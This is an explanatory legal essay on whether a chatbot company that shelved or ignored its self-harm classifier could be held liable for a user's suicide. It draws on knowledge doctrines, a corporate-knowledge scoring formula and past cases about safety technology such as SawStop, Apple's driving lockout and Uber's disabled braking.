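Fernway knows that some users are in danger but not which ones. Courts have mostly dealt with this kind of knowledge in cases about counterfeit goods and pirated videos. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010, opinion by Judge Sack, reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency), the jeweler Tiffany had run surveys in which it bought silver jewelry sold under its name on eBay and judged about three-quarters of it to be fake. The trial judge found the surveys flawed but accepted that a significant portion of the jewelry was counterfeit and that eBay had general notice of the problem.

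Under trademark law, eBay would be liable if it kept serving sellers whom it knew or "had reason to know" were infringing. Tiffany argued that the evidence as a whole put eBay on notice of a substantial problem, and that eBay had to act on it. The appeals court disagreed because liability required "some contemporary knowledge of which particular listings are infringing," and eBay had removed the listings that Tiffany reported. The court added that a company with reason to suspect its users of infringement cannot shield itself from learning about particular infringing sales "by looking the other way."

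The trial court's earlier ruling, *Tiffany (NJ) Inc. et al v. eBay Inc* (S.D.N.Y. 2008), is closer to the case of an unused classifier. eBay had refused to monitor its site and remove suspicious Tiffany listings before they became public, and the court held that general knowledge of counterfeiting did not make it liable for refusing. But eBay was a sympathetic defendant. It spent up to $20 million a year on trust and safety, and ran a "fraud engine" that searched listings using about 90 keywords specific to Tiffany. It also never handled the jewelry, and detecting a fake often takes a physical inspection. Fernway has the whole conversation on its servers, and with the shelved tool, it isn't using its equivalent of eBay's fraud engine at all.

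The Second Circuit reached a similar result under copyright law in *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.* (2012). A statute protected YouTube from liability for its users' infringing uploads unless it knew of the infringement, or of facts that made it apparent, and failed to remove the material promptly. YouTube's employees had estimated that 75 to 80 percent of its streams contained copyrighted material. The court held that such estimates were not enough on their own, because YouTube could remove a video only if it knew which one to remove. But it sent the case back to the trial court because of internal emails about particular clips. In one exchange, a founder wanted to reject some beer commercials, and another founder asked to leave them up "another week or two."

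*Viacom* also explains that a company has "red flag" knowledge if it was actually aware of facts that would have made the specific infringement obvious to a reasonable person. This test is hard to meet. In *Capitol Records, LLC v. Vimeo, LLC* (2016), the same appeals court held that showing a Vimeo employee had watched some of a video that played a recognizable song was not enough by itself to establish red flag knowledge. A Fernway reviewer who skims an ambiguous conversation could make the same defense.

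These rulings are weaker precedents for a suit over a suicide than they appear. Viacom had argued that general awareness should oblige YouTube to take commercially reasonable steps, and the court rejected this as an "amorphous obligation" that did not fit the statute. But negligence law does impose such obligations. The owner of a public swimming pool has to provide a lifeguard even without knowing which child will get into difficulty. If Fernway owes its users a duty of care, its knowledge that about 300 of them are in danger each week could be enough to require a general precaution.

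### When even specific knowledge is not enough

The law is different when a company is accused of helping someone else commit a wrong. The Supreme Court case *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an attack on an Istanbul nightclub in which a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people. One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that covers anyone who aids an act of terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance." The family alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS was using their platforms and had done too little to remove it.

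The Court unanimously rejected the claim. According to its official summary, aiding requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and weaker proof of knowledge calls for stronger proof of assistance, or the reverse. The family's complaint was mostly about inaction, and they had identified no duty requiring a communications service to cut off customers it discovers are using it for illicit ends. Even if there were such a duty, breaching it would not have made the companies participants in this attack.

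In March 2026 the Court went further in *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had won a billion-dollar verdict against Cox, an internet provider that had received more than 160,000 notices about subscribers' infringement, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Cox therefore had the specific knowledge that eBay lacked, but the Court still ruled in its favor. Crouch (2026) explains in *Knowledge Isn’t Enough* that a provider is now liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, so continuing to serve known infringers is not enough.

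Justice Thomas wrote for seven justices. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win because it lacked the necessary intent, but complained that the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability" (Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026)). In *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, Mann can imagine lawyers citing the decision in future disputes over AI systems that go wrong.

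Companies like Fernway will find both decisions useful when a user attacks someone and the victim accuses the company of aiding the attack. Proving knowledge is already difficult in such a case. Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) predicted that it would be hard to show that a model's creator knew a terrorist group was using the model for a particular harmful purpose. A classifier's log might now provide some of that proof, but after *Taamneh* the victim would also have to show culpable participation.

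The decisions have less bearing on a user's suicide because there is no other wrongdoer for Fernway to have aided, so the family's claim concerns Fernway's own carelessness. The comparison with Cox is also imperfect because Cox only carried its subscribers' data, while a chatbot reads each message and writes a reply.

### From "could have known" to "should have known"

The basic argument for holding Fernway responsible can be set out in five steps:

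1. The man's messages, which were on Fernway's servers, showed that he was in danger.
2. Fernway had a system that could have found those messages cheaply.
3. So Fernway could have known that he was in danger.
4. So Fernway should have known.
5. So a court should treat Fernway as if it did know.

The first two steps are matters of evidence, and the third follows from them. The move from the fourth step to the fifth only applies the definition of constructive knowledge. The gap in the argument is the move from "could" to "should." A hotel manager with a master key could easily look into every room each evening to check whether any guest had collapsed. If a guest collapses and dies during the night, the manager could have known, but few people would say that she should have. Guests do not expect her to enter their rooms, and she had no reason to enter this one.

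The argument lacks a premise that Fernway had a duty to inquire. Kennedy's dissent in *Jewell* mentions such a duty when it describes constructive knowledge as belonging to someone who "fails to discharge a duty to inform himself." Without that duty, not knowing is not a failure, even if finding out would have been easy.

When a search costs almost nothing and a life is at stake, the low cost may create a moral duty to search, and Singer's principle supports this view. It does not create a legal duty, because ability and foreseeability are not enough by themselves. A defender of the original argument who relies on the low cost also counts only the cost of computing, but searching everyone's messages harms privacy and produces false alarms. The low cost does become a powerful argument once some other source has established a duty of care, because it is then hard for Fernway to explain why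 a reasonable company would not have looked.

Red flags are the most familiar reason to look. If another guest reports cries from room 12, the manager should knock on that door, though she has no reason to open the others. Just Security describes a case of ignored warnings, *People v. Knoller*, in which two dogs killed a woman in the hallway of her apartment building. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs in about 30 earlier incidents, and several people had told the owner to muzzle and train them.

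Red flags matter less in copyright law than in negligence. *Viacom* quotes a lower court's view that the facts a company already has "are not 'red flags'" if it would have to investigate to identify material as infringing. In negligence, a warning can be a good reason to investigate even if it proves nothing. An email to Fernway from the man's sister would be a reason to check his account. A series of deaths among users would be a reason to test how well the chatbot handles a crisis, though not necessarily to examine everyone's conversations.

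Legislatures can also create a duty to inquire or rule one out. Under the statute in *Viacom*, a company does not have to monitor its service to keep its protection, and the court found this incompatible with any broad duty to search for infringement. But the court held that willful blindness could still count as knowledge under the statute, so YouTube did not have to look for infringing videos but could not deliberately avoid confirming ones it strongly suspected. Some statutes have their own rules for what a company must know about a user's age.

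Industry practice helps to show what a reasonable company would do, but it doesn't establish that a company owes anyone a duty. If Fernway already owes its users care, and most of its rivals check conversations for signs of suicide, Fernway will struggle to justify never having considered doing the same. Industry practice is little help when the capability is latent, because Fernway's rivals may not have noticed it either.

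### One death at every rung

Much depends on the state of mind of the people in charge, as a hypothetical case shows. On Monday a man tells Fernway's chatbot that he will kill himself on Friday. Fernway has a classifier that would have given his message a very high risk score, but it has never put the classifier into service. The chatbot gives an ordinary reply, and on Friday the man kills himself. Assume that Fernway owes its users a duty of care and that its head of safety is the person whose knowledge counts.

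If an engineer fixing an unrelated bug shows her the message on Tuesday, she has actual knowledge. If she then does nothing, the family can use that knowledge in a negligence claim, and a prosecutor can use it under any statute that requires knowledge and covers her conduct. A charge of aiding a suicide would still probably fail, because nothing suggests she wanted him to die.

Suppose instead that the engineer has tried the classifier on that week's conversations. He tells her that it flagged one account, and that the last five it flagged all belonged to people planning suicide. She tells him to delete the result unread, because anyone who read it would have to do something. This is willful blindness, because she believed that this particular user was very probably in danger and acted to avoid confirming it.

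She may suspect nothing about any particular user but know from a test that hundreds are in danger each week and that the classifier would find half of them. If she keeps it off only to save the reviewers' wages, she is arguably reckless. Her general knowledge would not have been enough to make eBay liable, but it counts here because recklessness depends on knowing about a risk, not about particular people. Fernway would reply that the classifier's false alarms justified the risk.

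In a case of constructive knowledge, she has seen no test results and has never asked about the classifier. But two clinics have complained that the chatbot misses obvious crises, and Fernway's main rivals all check for them. A reasonable person in her job would have investigated, so the family can sue for negligence, though they cannot show that she consciously ignored anything.

Finally, suppose that engineers built the classifier to sort customers' complaints by mood, and nobody at Fernway or elsewhere has noticed that it also identifies suicidal users. There have been no complaints about the chatbot's handling of such users and no earlier deaths. Fernway could have known about the man, in the sense that its software could find him, but the company had no reason to look. A negligence claim based on the idle classifier should fail, though the family could still argue that the chatbot was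 a defective product.

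## Does a machine's detection count as the company's knowledge?

In each version of the idle-classifier hypothetical, the answer depended on what Fernway's head of safety knew or suspected. The ignored flag is a harder case because nobody read the man's message after Fernway's classifier gave it a high score and put it in a queue. If Fernway knew he was in danger, it knew only through its software. Judges developed the existing rules for companies that learned things through their employees. Under those rules, an unread flag is probably not knowledge, although it can be strong evidence of what the company should have known.

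### Directing minds and collective knowledge

A company has no mind of its own, so courts attribute to it the knowledge of certain people, but they differ over which people. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) distinguishes two main approaches. The narrower one, the identification doctrine, attributes to the company only the knowledge of its "directing mind and will," in practice its most senior people. Under this doctrine, if a junior reviewer at Fernway had read the man's message and done nothing, her knowledge would not have counted as Fernway's.

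American federal law counts more people's knowledge as the company's. In a 1909 case about a railroad, the Supreme Court ruled that companies may be "charged with the knowledge and purposes of their agents," as long as the agents were acting within their authority. Under that rule, the reviewer's knowledge would be Fernway's, however junior she was. But *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* points out that managers could get around the rule by dividing up the work so that no single employee understood what the company was doing.

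The broader approach, collective knowledge, fills that gap. Lawyers usually trace it to the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). James McDonough, a regular customer at one branch, withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984. Each time, he handed a teller two to four checks, all for less than $10,000, and received a single sum of cash. Federal rules required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, but the bank reported none of the withdrawals until it received a grand jury subpoena.

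The trial judge told jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew through their work. If three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, "the bank knows them all." The bank objected that jurors could then convict it merely for having poor internal communications. The appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge into small parts, which together make up what the company knows.

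Under the decision, adding up employees' knowledge was not enough to convict the bank. Jurors also had to find that it acted willfully, for example through "flagrant organizational indifference" to its obligations. They may not have needed to add up knowledge at all, since a former teller testified that her head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer." But the jury acquitted the head teller, a colleague and McDonough himself, and convicted only the bank. According to Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026), the government and courts have invoked collective knowledge only occasionally since.

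Suppose a Fernway engineer fixing a storage problem notices account 4471 in a file but does not know what the file is for. A colleague knows that the software adds an account to this file only when its user is very probably suicidal, but she has never opened the file. Neither employee knows that the user of account 4471 is in danger, but under the First Circuit's approach, Fernway does.

If the engineer had never seen the file, no employee would have known about account 4471, though the colleague would still have known what the file meant. The classifier's detection could not fill that gap, because the doctrine adds up what employees know, and a classifier is neither an employee nor, legally, the company's agent. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency* that agency requires consent and a shared understanding between two legal persons, and that software is legally just property.

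### Whose knowledge counts when programs make the deal

Courts have already had to decide what a company knew when its software acted with no employee watching. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which a firm called B2C2 traded automatically. B2C2's programmer, Boonen, had set its software to offer the currency ether at 10 bitcoin each, far above the market price, whenever the exchange had almost no other orders. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine created this situation, and Quoine's software bought ether for two customers at B2C2's price, the best available. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

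Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 knew, or should have known, about the mistake. But nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades until after they had happened. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) held that when deterministic programs (those that always give the same output for the same input) make a contract, what matters is what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the contract was formed. He need not have foreseen the precise mistake. The court asked whether Boonen, the programmer, knew or should have known that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he meant to take advantage of such a mistake. B2C2 won because he had chosen the price mainly to protect the company if something unexpected happened.

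Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what B2C2 would have thought if it had known the circumstances of the trades as they occurred. The answer was clear because when B2C2 saw the trades the next morning, it immediately emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown." The majority considered it artificial to imagine people reviewing trades that both sides had agreed to leave to computers.

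Under the majority's method, a court would ask what the engineers who built Fernway's classifier knew. They knew what kinds of messages it would flag, and if they later learned that nobody was reading the queue, that would count too. But they knew nothing about this particular man. Mance would have a court ask what a reviewer would have thought on reading the flagged message, which is probably that the man was in danger. His method suits the ignored flag better because Fernway, unlike the two trading firms, had set up its system so that a person would review what it flagged.

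Neither opinion settles the matter, because the case was about undoing a bargain, not protecting anyone from injury. The majority's reasoning also doesn't apply well to trained classifiers. A classifier may well give the same message the same score every time, but no engineer wrote the rule that produces the score, so the engineer's intentions reveal less about it. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that might be said to have "a mind of its own." *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses systems whose output can vary even when the input does not.

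### The extended corporate mind

Some scholars argue that a company knows what its computer systems contain, even if no employee has read it. They draw on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that objects outside the body can be part of a person's mind. Their best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up in a notebook what other people would remember. Perrier describes how legal scholars, including Mihailis Diamantis in "The Extended Corporate Mind," have applied this idea to companies by treating servers, databases and algorithms as parts of a company's mind.

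In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis also objects more generally that courts have no separate test for knowledge, as opposed to intent or recklessness, and apply one approach to all companies, although what knowledge involves depends on how large a company is and what industry it is in.

The comparison with Otto helps Fernway more than it might seem. Otto consults his notebook constantly and acts on what he finds. If he had stopped opening it months ago, it would be odd to say that he still knew the addresses in it. Fernway's unread queue is like that abandoned notebook. The comparison would favor the family if Fernway had used the flags for another purpose. For example, if a high score automatically kept advertisements out of a conversation, Fernway would be relying on the detection to protect its advertisers while denying that it knew what the software had detected.

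### Perrier's measure of corporate knowledge

Perrier turns the idea of an extended corporate mind into a formula, based on the premise that a company's ignorance of a fact is harder to excuse when the company could have discovered it quickly and reliably. A board that could have discovered a fact in milliseconds has a weaker excuse for not knowing it than one that would have needed a team of archivists for months.

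The formula scores a procedure for establishing a particular fact. The procedure can go wrong in three ways. Retrieval error means missing the relevant information or finding the wrong information. Generation error means that a language model invents or misstates something when it summarizes what it found. Verification error means that the final check gives the wrong answer. If these errors are independent of one another, they combine as follows:

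Total error = 1 − (1 − retrieval error) × (1 − generation error) × (1 − verification error)

Perrier then applies a discount for cost, which can be measured in time:

Cost discount = 1 ÷ (1 + cost ÷ reference time)

The reference time depends on the context. An instant procedure has a discount factor of 1, and one that takes the reference time has a factor of one half. A procedure's score is its discount factor multiplied by (1 − total error), so it lies between 0 and 1.

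Suppose Fernway has a tool that finds the relevant messages in a user's history and passes them to a classifier. The tool's retrieval error is 0.02, and its generation error is 0 because it writes no text. The classifier's verification error is 0.10. The procedure takes 2 seconds, and the reference time is 60 seconds.

- Total error = 1 − 0.98 × 1 × 0.90 = 0.118
- Cost discount = 1 ÷ (1 + 2/60) = 0.968
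- Score = 0.968 × 0.882 = about 0.85

If a company has several ways of finding something out, its overall score is the highest score among them. Fernway could also have a reviewer read the user's whole history. If this took ten minutes and had a total error of 0.05, it would score 0.09 because it is so slow, and Fernway's overall score would still be 0.85. A company counts as knowing a fact if its overall score reaches a threshold, which Perrier sets at 0.7 in a simulation.

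Different uses of the score correspond to different legal states of mind.

| State of mind | Test in Perrier's framework |
|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The company ran a procedure, and even a cautious estimate of its score meets a high threshold |
| Constructive knowledge | The best available procedure meets a threshold of reasonableness, but the company did not run it |
| Willful blindness | The company was aware that the fact was probably true and deliberately avoided a procedure scoring close to 1 |
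| Recklessness | The company relied on a procedure despite evidence that it was unreliable, or without testing it at all |
| Negligence | The company's systems could establish too few of the facts that matter legally |

The cautious estimate for actual knowledge comes from what Perrier calls a validation certificate, which records the procedure's measured cost and upper limits on its error rates. For negligence, a separate index adds up the facts whose scores meet their thresholds, weighted by importance.

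Under these tests, the ignored flag could amount to actual knowledge, because Fernway ran the classifier. In one of Perrier's examples, a medical device maker's monitoring software reports a failure rate of 0.1%, twice the permitted limit. The maker then has actual knowledge of a potential defect, and failing to act would be reckless. The test does not require a person to have read the report. The shelved tool would give Fernway constructive knowledge, and so might the latent capability, if asking the general model counts as an available procedure. The high threshold is harder to classify, because the classifier ran but scored the man too low to trigger an alert.

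### Problems with the score

The formula is less objective than it looks, because somebody has to choose the thresholds and the reference time. Changing the reference time from 60 seconds to 5 lowers the score of Fernway's tool from 0.85 to 0.63. With a threshold of 0.7, Fernway would no longer count as knowing something it counted as knowing before, although its software had not changed. Perrier accepts that the thresholds are normative and suggests that researchers could base them on regulators' guidance and enforcement. That might make them more consistent, but they would still be judgments about how much to demand of a company.

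The simulation shows another difficulty, which is that a company can find the right answer and still not count as knowing it because its search was too slow. It compares two imaginary companies that hold the same 62 documents, some of which use euphemisms such as "market harmony" for price fixing. One company searches for keywords, while the other uses software that searches by meaning and a language model that checks the results. On two of the four test questions, the keyword search found everything it needed, without error, in about six simulated seconds. It scored only about 0.63, while the faster company scored 0.83, and it fell below the threshold for knowledge because it was less than two seconds too slow. Speed matters to whether a company should have searched, but a company that already has the answer knows it.

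The score also has no term for the base rate. A score of 0.85 describes how quick and reliable the procedure is, not how likely a flagged user is to be in danger. If only one user in 10,000 is suicidal, a classifier with a 10% error rate may flag mostly people who are safe. This is especially important for willful blindness, because the Supreme Court's test in the deep fryer case requires a belief that the fact is highly probable. Perrier's definition states that requirement, but a high score cannot show that it is met. The framework does ask companies to check calibration, which means that predictions made with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. A well-calibrated probability for each user would reflect the base rate, but the formula does not use one.

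Even an accurate flag may not establish that a user is in danger. Engineers often test a self-harm classifier by comparing its output with labels that people have given to the same messages. A low error rate then shows that the classifier's output usually matches those people's labels for which messages express a wish to die. It does not show how many of the people who wrote these messages were in danger, and a novelist's draft may fit the category perfectly. To measure that, Fernway would need to learn what happened to its users afterwards, which it rarely does. Fernway could therefore know that a man's message matches the self-harm category without knowing that he is likely to kill himself.

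The formula for constructive knowledge also does not distinguish "could have known" from "should have known," since the hotel manager with a master key would score very high on it. Perrier partly avoids this problem by limiting the formula to legally relevant facts. But whether each user's suicide risk is such a fact depends on whether Fernway had a duty to look for it, and a court would have to decide that question before using the formula.

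### Logs as evidence of what a developer could foresee

Mukherjee and Chang treat an AI system's output as evidence about the people who made it, which avoids the question of whether software can know anything. To assess legal fault, they use the goals that developers gave the system as evidence of intent, its predictions as evidence of what the developers could foresee, and its safeguards as evidence of how much care they took. They call this a "permeable" legal fiction because a court examines the system as if it had purposes and foresight, but only to look through it to the people responsible, without making the system a defendant.

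Many AI systems record risk scores or warnings. Mukherjee and Chang compare these records to the internal safety reports that courts have long accepted as evidence of what a manufacturer knew. In a civil suit over the Ford Pinto, for example, the court relied on Ford's own cost-benefit analyses. Mukherjee and Chang argue that a developer cannot call a harm unforeseeable when its own system logged the risk. The logs can also help a court decide whether a precaution was worth taking, because they contain estimates of how likely and how serious the harm was.

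This approach suits the case of the ignored flag because the family would not have to prove that Fernway knew about the man on the night he died. If the logs contained thousands of high-scoring messages over several months, a court could conclude that a reasonable company would have foreseen a death and kept reading the queue. A single flag would be much weaker evidence, because every classifier produces some false alarms. The family would still have to prove causation, which the framework does not address, and the logs would not satisfy a statute that requires actual knowledge.

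A log can be useful evidence even if the rest of the system did not use the data in it. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian trapped underneath it. As Mukherjee and Chang recount, the car's sensors had detected and tracked the pedestrian, but its software misclassified the collision and made the car pull over. The sensor data shows that the car already had the information needed to avoid dragging the pedestrian, which makes the software's design harder to defend, though it would be misleading to say that Cruise knew where the pedestrian was.

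Mukherjee and Chang also claim that the better a system predicts, the greater its developer's duty to monitor its predictions and act on them. This claim is more doubtful. They base it on the principle that courts expect people with superior skills to use them, but that principle concerns how carefully someone must act when they already have a duty of care. A surgeon must operate with a surgeon's skill, but she does not have to examine strangers on a train just because she would be good at spotting their illnesses.

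Mukherjee and Chang also suggest that a developer can be responsible for foreseeing risks described in its model's training data. This could help a family whose case involves a latent capability, which leaves no log. But developers train large language models on so much text that it covers almost every known danger. If all of it counted, nearly any harm would be foreseeable, and foreseeability would no longer limit liability. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that courts would have to work out how far this idea extends. They also cite a narrower rule from product liability that is easier to defend, which charges sellers with knowledge of "what reasonable testing would reveal." Under that rule, the family would have to show that a reasonable developer in Fernway's position would have tested whether its model could recognize suicidal users.

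## When have courts required companies to use a safety technology they had?

Courts have long judged what a reasonable company would do with new safety technology. In an injury suit, a judge or jury decides after the harm whether the company should have taken a precaution, and if so, the company may have to pay damages. Courts do not usually order companies to install anything in these suits. Some companies have lost even though they did not own the technology, and others have won despite having patented or built it. A company's ownership of the technology mostly helps a claimant prove that the company breached its duty of care, but many of these claims failed for other reasons.

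### Tugboat radios and the Hand formula

In March 1928 two tugs, the Montrose and the T. J. Hooper, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. Two barges sank in a gale off the New Jersey coast, and their owner sued the tugs' owner for its own loss and for the cargo (Whitney, *Case brief*). Radio stations had broadcast warnings of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. Four other tugs on the same route had reliable radios and avoided the storm, according to Casebriefs.

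In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit ruled against the owner of tugs that lacked working radios. Most tug companies did not supply radios, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that courts ultimately decide how much care the law requires. A suitable radio was cheap, and it was reliable if the crew looked after it. According to H2O's *The T.J. Hooper*, the claimants also presented evidence that the captains would have turned back if they had heard the weather reports by radio.

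The decision is a little less bold than its reputation suggests. Hand observed that the industry had no settled custom about radios. Some owners already supplied them, so he could compare the defendant with those competitors.

Fifteen years later Hand expressed the idea of reasonable care as a formula, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore, and the court had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone aboard. Hand wrote that this depended on three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P), and the size of the loss if an accident happened (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

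B < P × L

Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone on the barge during working hours in daylight.

The formula might apply to Fernway's shelved tool as follows. Reviewers for the tool would cost $1.5 million a year. Fernway's tests suggest a 50% chance that the tool would prevent one death in that time, and a death counts as a loss of $10 million. The tool would avert an expected loss of 0.5 × $10 million = $5 million, which is more than the reviewers would cost, so Fernway should turn it on.

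But the burden includes more than reviewers' wages. If the tool also led reviewers to read 40,000 private conversations a year for nothing, and each intrusion counted as a $100 loss, the burden would rise by $4 million, to a total of $5.5 million, and leaving the tool off would no longer be negligent. Nobody knows what dollar value to put on such an intrusion, and at $50 leaving the tool off would be negligent again. The formula is most useful for showing which facts matter. It also assumes that the defendant already owes a duty of care.

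### Alternative designs and the SawStop cases

Under the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on product liability, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The claimant typically has to show that the alternative was feasible when the company sold the product and would have prevented or reduced the injury. Courts also consider how the alternative would have affected the product's price and usefulness. The claimant does not have to build the alternative, because an expert can testify that a manufacturer could have built it.

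The alternative design must still be a version of the same product. A chatbot with the shelved tool switched on would clearly qualify, but a family could not win just by arguing that Fernway should have sold a crossword app instead.

A manufacturer can lose under this test even if the safer design belongs to someone else. Around 2000, Stephen Gass developed SawStop, a safety system for table saws. The blade carries a small electrical signal that changes when skin touches it. A brake then stops the blade within milliseconds, usually leaving only a small cut. Gass offered licenses to the major manufacturers, but they did not adopt the system.

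Carlos Osorio badly injured his hand in 2005 while cutting wood on a Ryobi saw that had no flesh-detecting brake. He sued the manufacturer, One World Technologies, and a federal jury in Boston awarded him $1.5 million. The company argued that he was challenging the whole category of cheap, portable saws, since the brake would have made its saw heavier and much more expensive. In *Osorio v. One World Technologies* (2011), the First Circuit upheld the verdict under Massachusetts law. It held that jurors could balance the added cost and weight against the injuries the brake would prevent, and that a higher price did not automatically defeat the claim.

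In *Stollings v. Ryobi Technologies*, an Illinois case about a similar injury and the same safety technology, the jury found for the manufacturer. The Seventh Circuit ordered a new trial in 2013 because the defense lawyers had improperly attacked the motives of Gass and the claimant's lawyer. It did not rule that the company should have lost. So *Osorio* allows a jury to hold a company liable for not adopting a competitor's safety technology, but doesn't establish that every company must adopt it.

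### Apple's patent for locking drivers' phones

Apple won two cases about distracted drivers in which it owned the safety technology at issue. It applied in 2008 for a patent on technology that lets a phone detect that its holder is driving and disable functions such as texting. It received the patent in 2014, according to Midpage's *Modisette v. Apple Inc*.

On Christmas Eve that year, the Modisette family stopped on a Texas highway because of police activity ahead. Garrett Wilhelm, who was using Apple's video-calling app FaceTime on an iPhone 6 Plus, drove into their car at highway speed. The crash killed five-year-old Moriah Modisette and seriously injured her parents and sister. The family alleged that Apple had failed to lock FaceTime while Wilhelm was driving "despite having the technical capability to do so," as quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Found Not Responsible in Fatal Car Crash Involving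 Distracted Driver* (2018).

A California appeals court rejected every claim. It rejected the negligence claims because it considered the connection between the phone's design and the injuries too remote for Apple to owe a duty of care. It rejected the remaining claims, including product liability, for lack of proximate cause. The court ruled on a demurrer, a motion arguing that a lawsuit must fail even if every fact the claimant alleges is true, so Apple never had to explain why it had not used its invention.

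The lockout was also less complete than what Fernway calls a shelved tool, though more complete than a latent capability. The family alleged that the phone had the necessary hardware, but Apple would still have had to configure it with software. A patent describes how something could work, so Apple could have held this one without having a product that reliably distinguished a driver from a passenger.

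The other case, *Meador v. Apple*, began with a crash in Texas in April 2013. Ashley Kubiak looked down to read a message on her iPhone 5 and looked up too late to avoid another vehicle. The crash killed two adults and left a child paraplegic. Kubiak was convicted of two counts of criminally negligent homicide (Fifth Circuit, 2018). The claimants argued that Apple should have used its lockout because a text message triggers an "unconscious and automatic, neurobiological compulsion" to respond (600 Camp, *No “neurobiological” stop on the Erie Railway*).

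This claim failed on cause in fact. A working lockout might well have prevented the crash, but Texas law also requires the product to have been a substantial factor in causing the harm. Justia's *Meador v. Apple, Inc* (2018) explains that the court declined to treat a driver's neurobiological response to a notification as such a factor. The judges considered an analogy with bars, which can be liable for crashes caused by drunk drivers they served, but concluded that it weighed against the claim. The Fifth Circuit, a federal court applying Texas law, was also unwilling to extend that law to a new theory.

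### Uber's disabled brakes

Uber had switched off a finished safety system before one of its self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. On the evening of 18 March, it struck Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

In Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Arizona, the self-driving software calculated 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed emergency braking. But Uber had set emergency braking to stay off while the computer was driving, to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior," according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018). Uber relied on the operator to brake, although the system was not designed to alert her. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's factory braking system. Federal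 investigators concluded that this system would probably have prevented the death, according to The Daily Beast's *Uber Turned Off Braking System in Fatal 2018 Autonomous Driving Test*.

Uber told investigators that it did this because Volvo had designed the brakes for a human driver and they were incompatible with Uber's own software at the time, according to Streetsblog USA. Two systems that can both take control of a car may interfere with each other, so disconnecting one can be sensible. Disconnecting it without an adequate replacement is much harder to defend. Fernway could face the same criticism if it switched off an old classifier because it conflicted with a new model, then left the new model with no way to respond to a crisis.

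The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates crashes, named the operator's distraction as the probable cause in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). She had been looking at her phone and turned back to the road only about a second before impact. But the agency also listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

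No court decided whether Uber was liable for switching off the automatic braking. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash, and prosecutors announced in 2019 that they would not charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. If the civil case had gone to trial, the family could not have shown jurors the NTSB's conclusions, because federal law bars their use as evidence in suits for damages. The family would have had to prove the same points through Uber's records and their own experts.

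### Tesla and the Benavides verdict

Tesla went to trial over a fatal crash and lost. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour before hitting a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

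In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a Model S crash that killed a pedestrian. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. This account comes from an Electrek report that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarized in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026).

The claims that reached the jury were for defective design and failure to warn. The claimants argued that Tesla could have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and done more to make sure they were paying attention. McGee's carelessness reduced Tesla's share of the responsibility but did not defeat the claim, whereas Wilhelm's helped Apple escape liability. One important difference is that Autopilot was still steering McGee's car when it crashed, although he had overridden its speed control by pressing the accelerator, while Apple's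 phone had no part in driving Wilhelm's car.

Tesla appealed. In July 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, and the attorneys general of Alabama and Georgia joined him. They argued that very large punitive awards discourage useful innovation and that the trial court should have applied a cap in Florida law. Uthmeier is also pursuing OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting. If the appeals court only reduces the punitive award, the finding of liability will stand.

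### Apple's abandoned scanning system

The dispute most like the case of Fernway's shelved tool concerns images of child sexual abuse. In 2021 Apple announced NeuralHash, which would have compared users' photos with databases of known abuse images before the photos reached its iCloud storage service. According to The Next Web's *Apple wins dismissal of iCloud child abuse imagery lawsuit*, Apple delayed the system within weeks, after criticism from researchers and others. It later abandoned the system.

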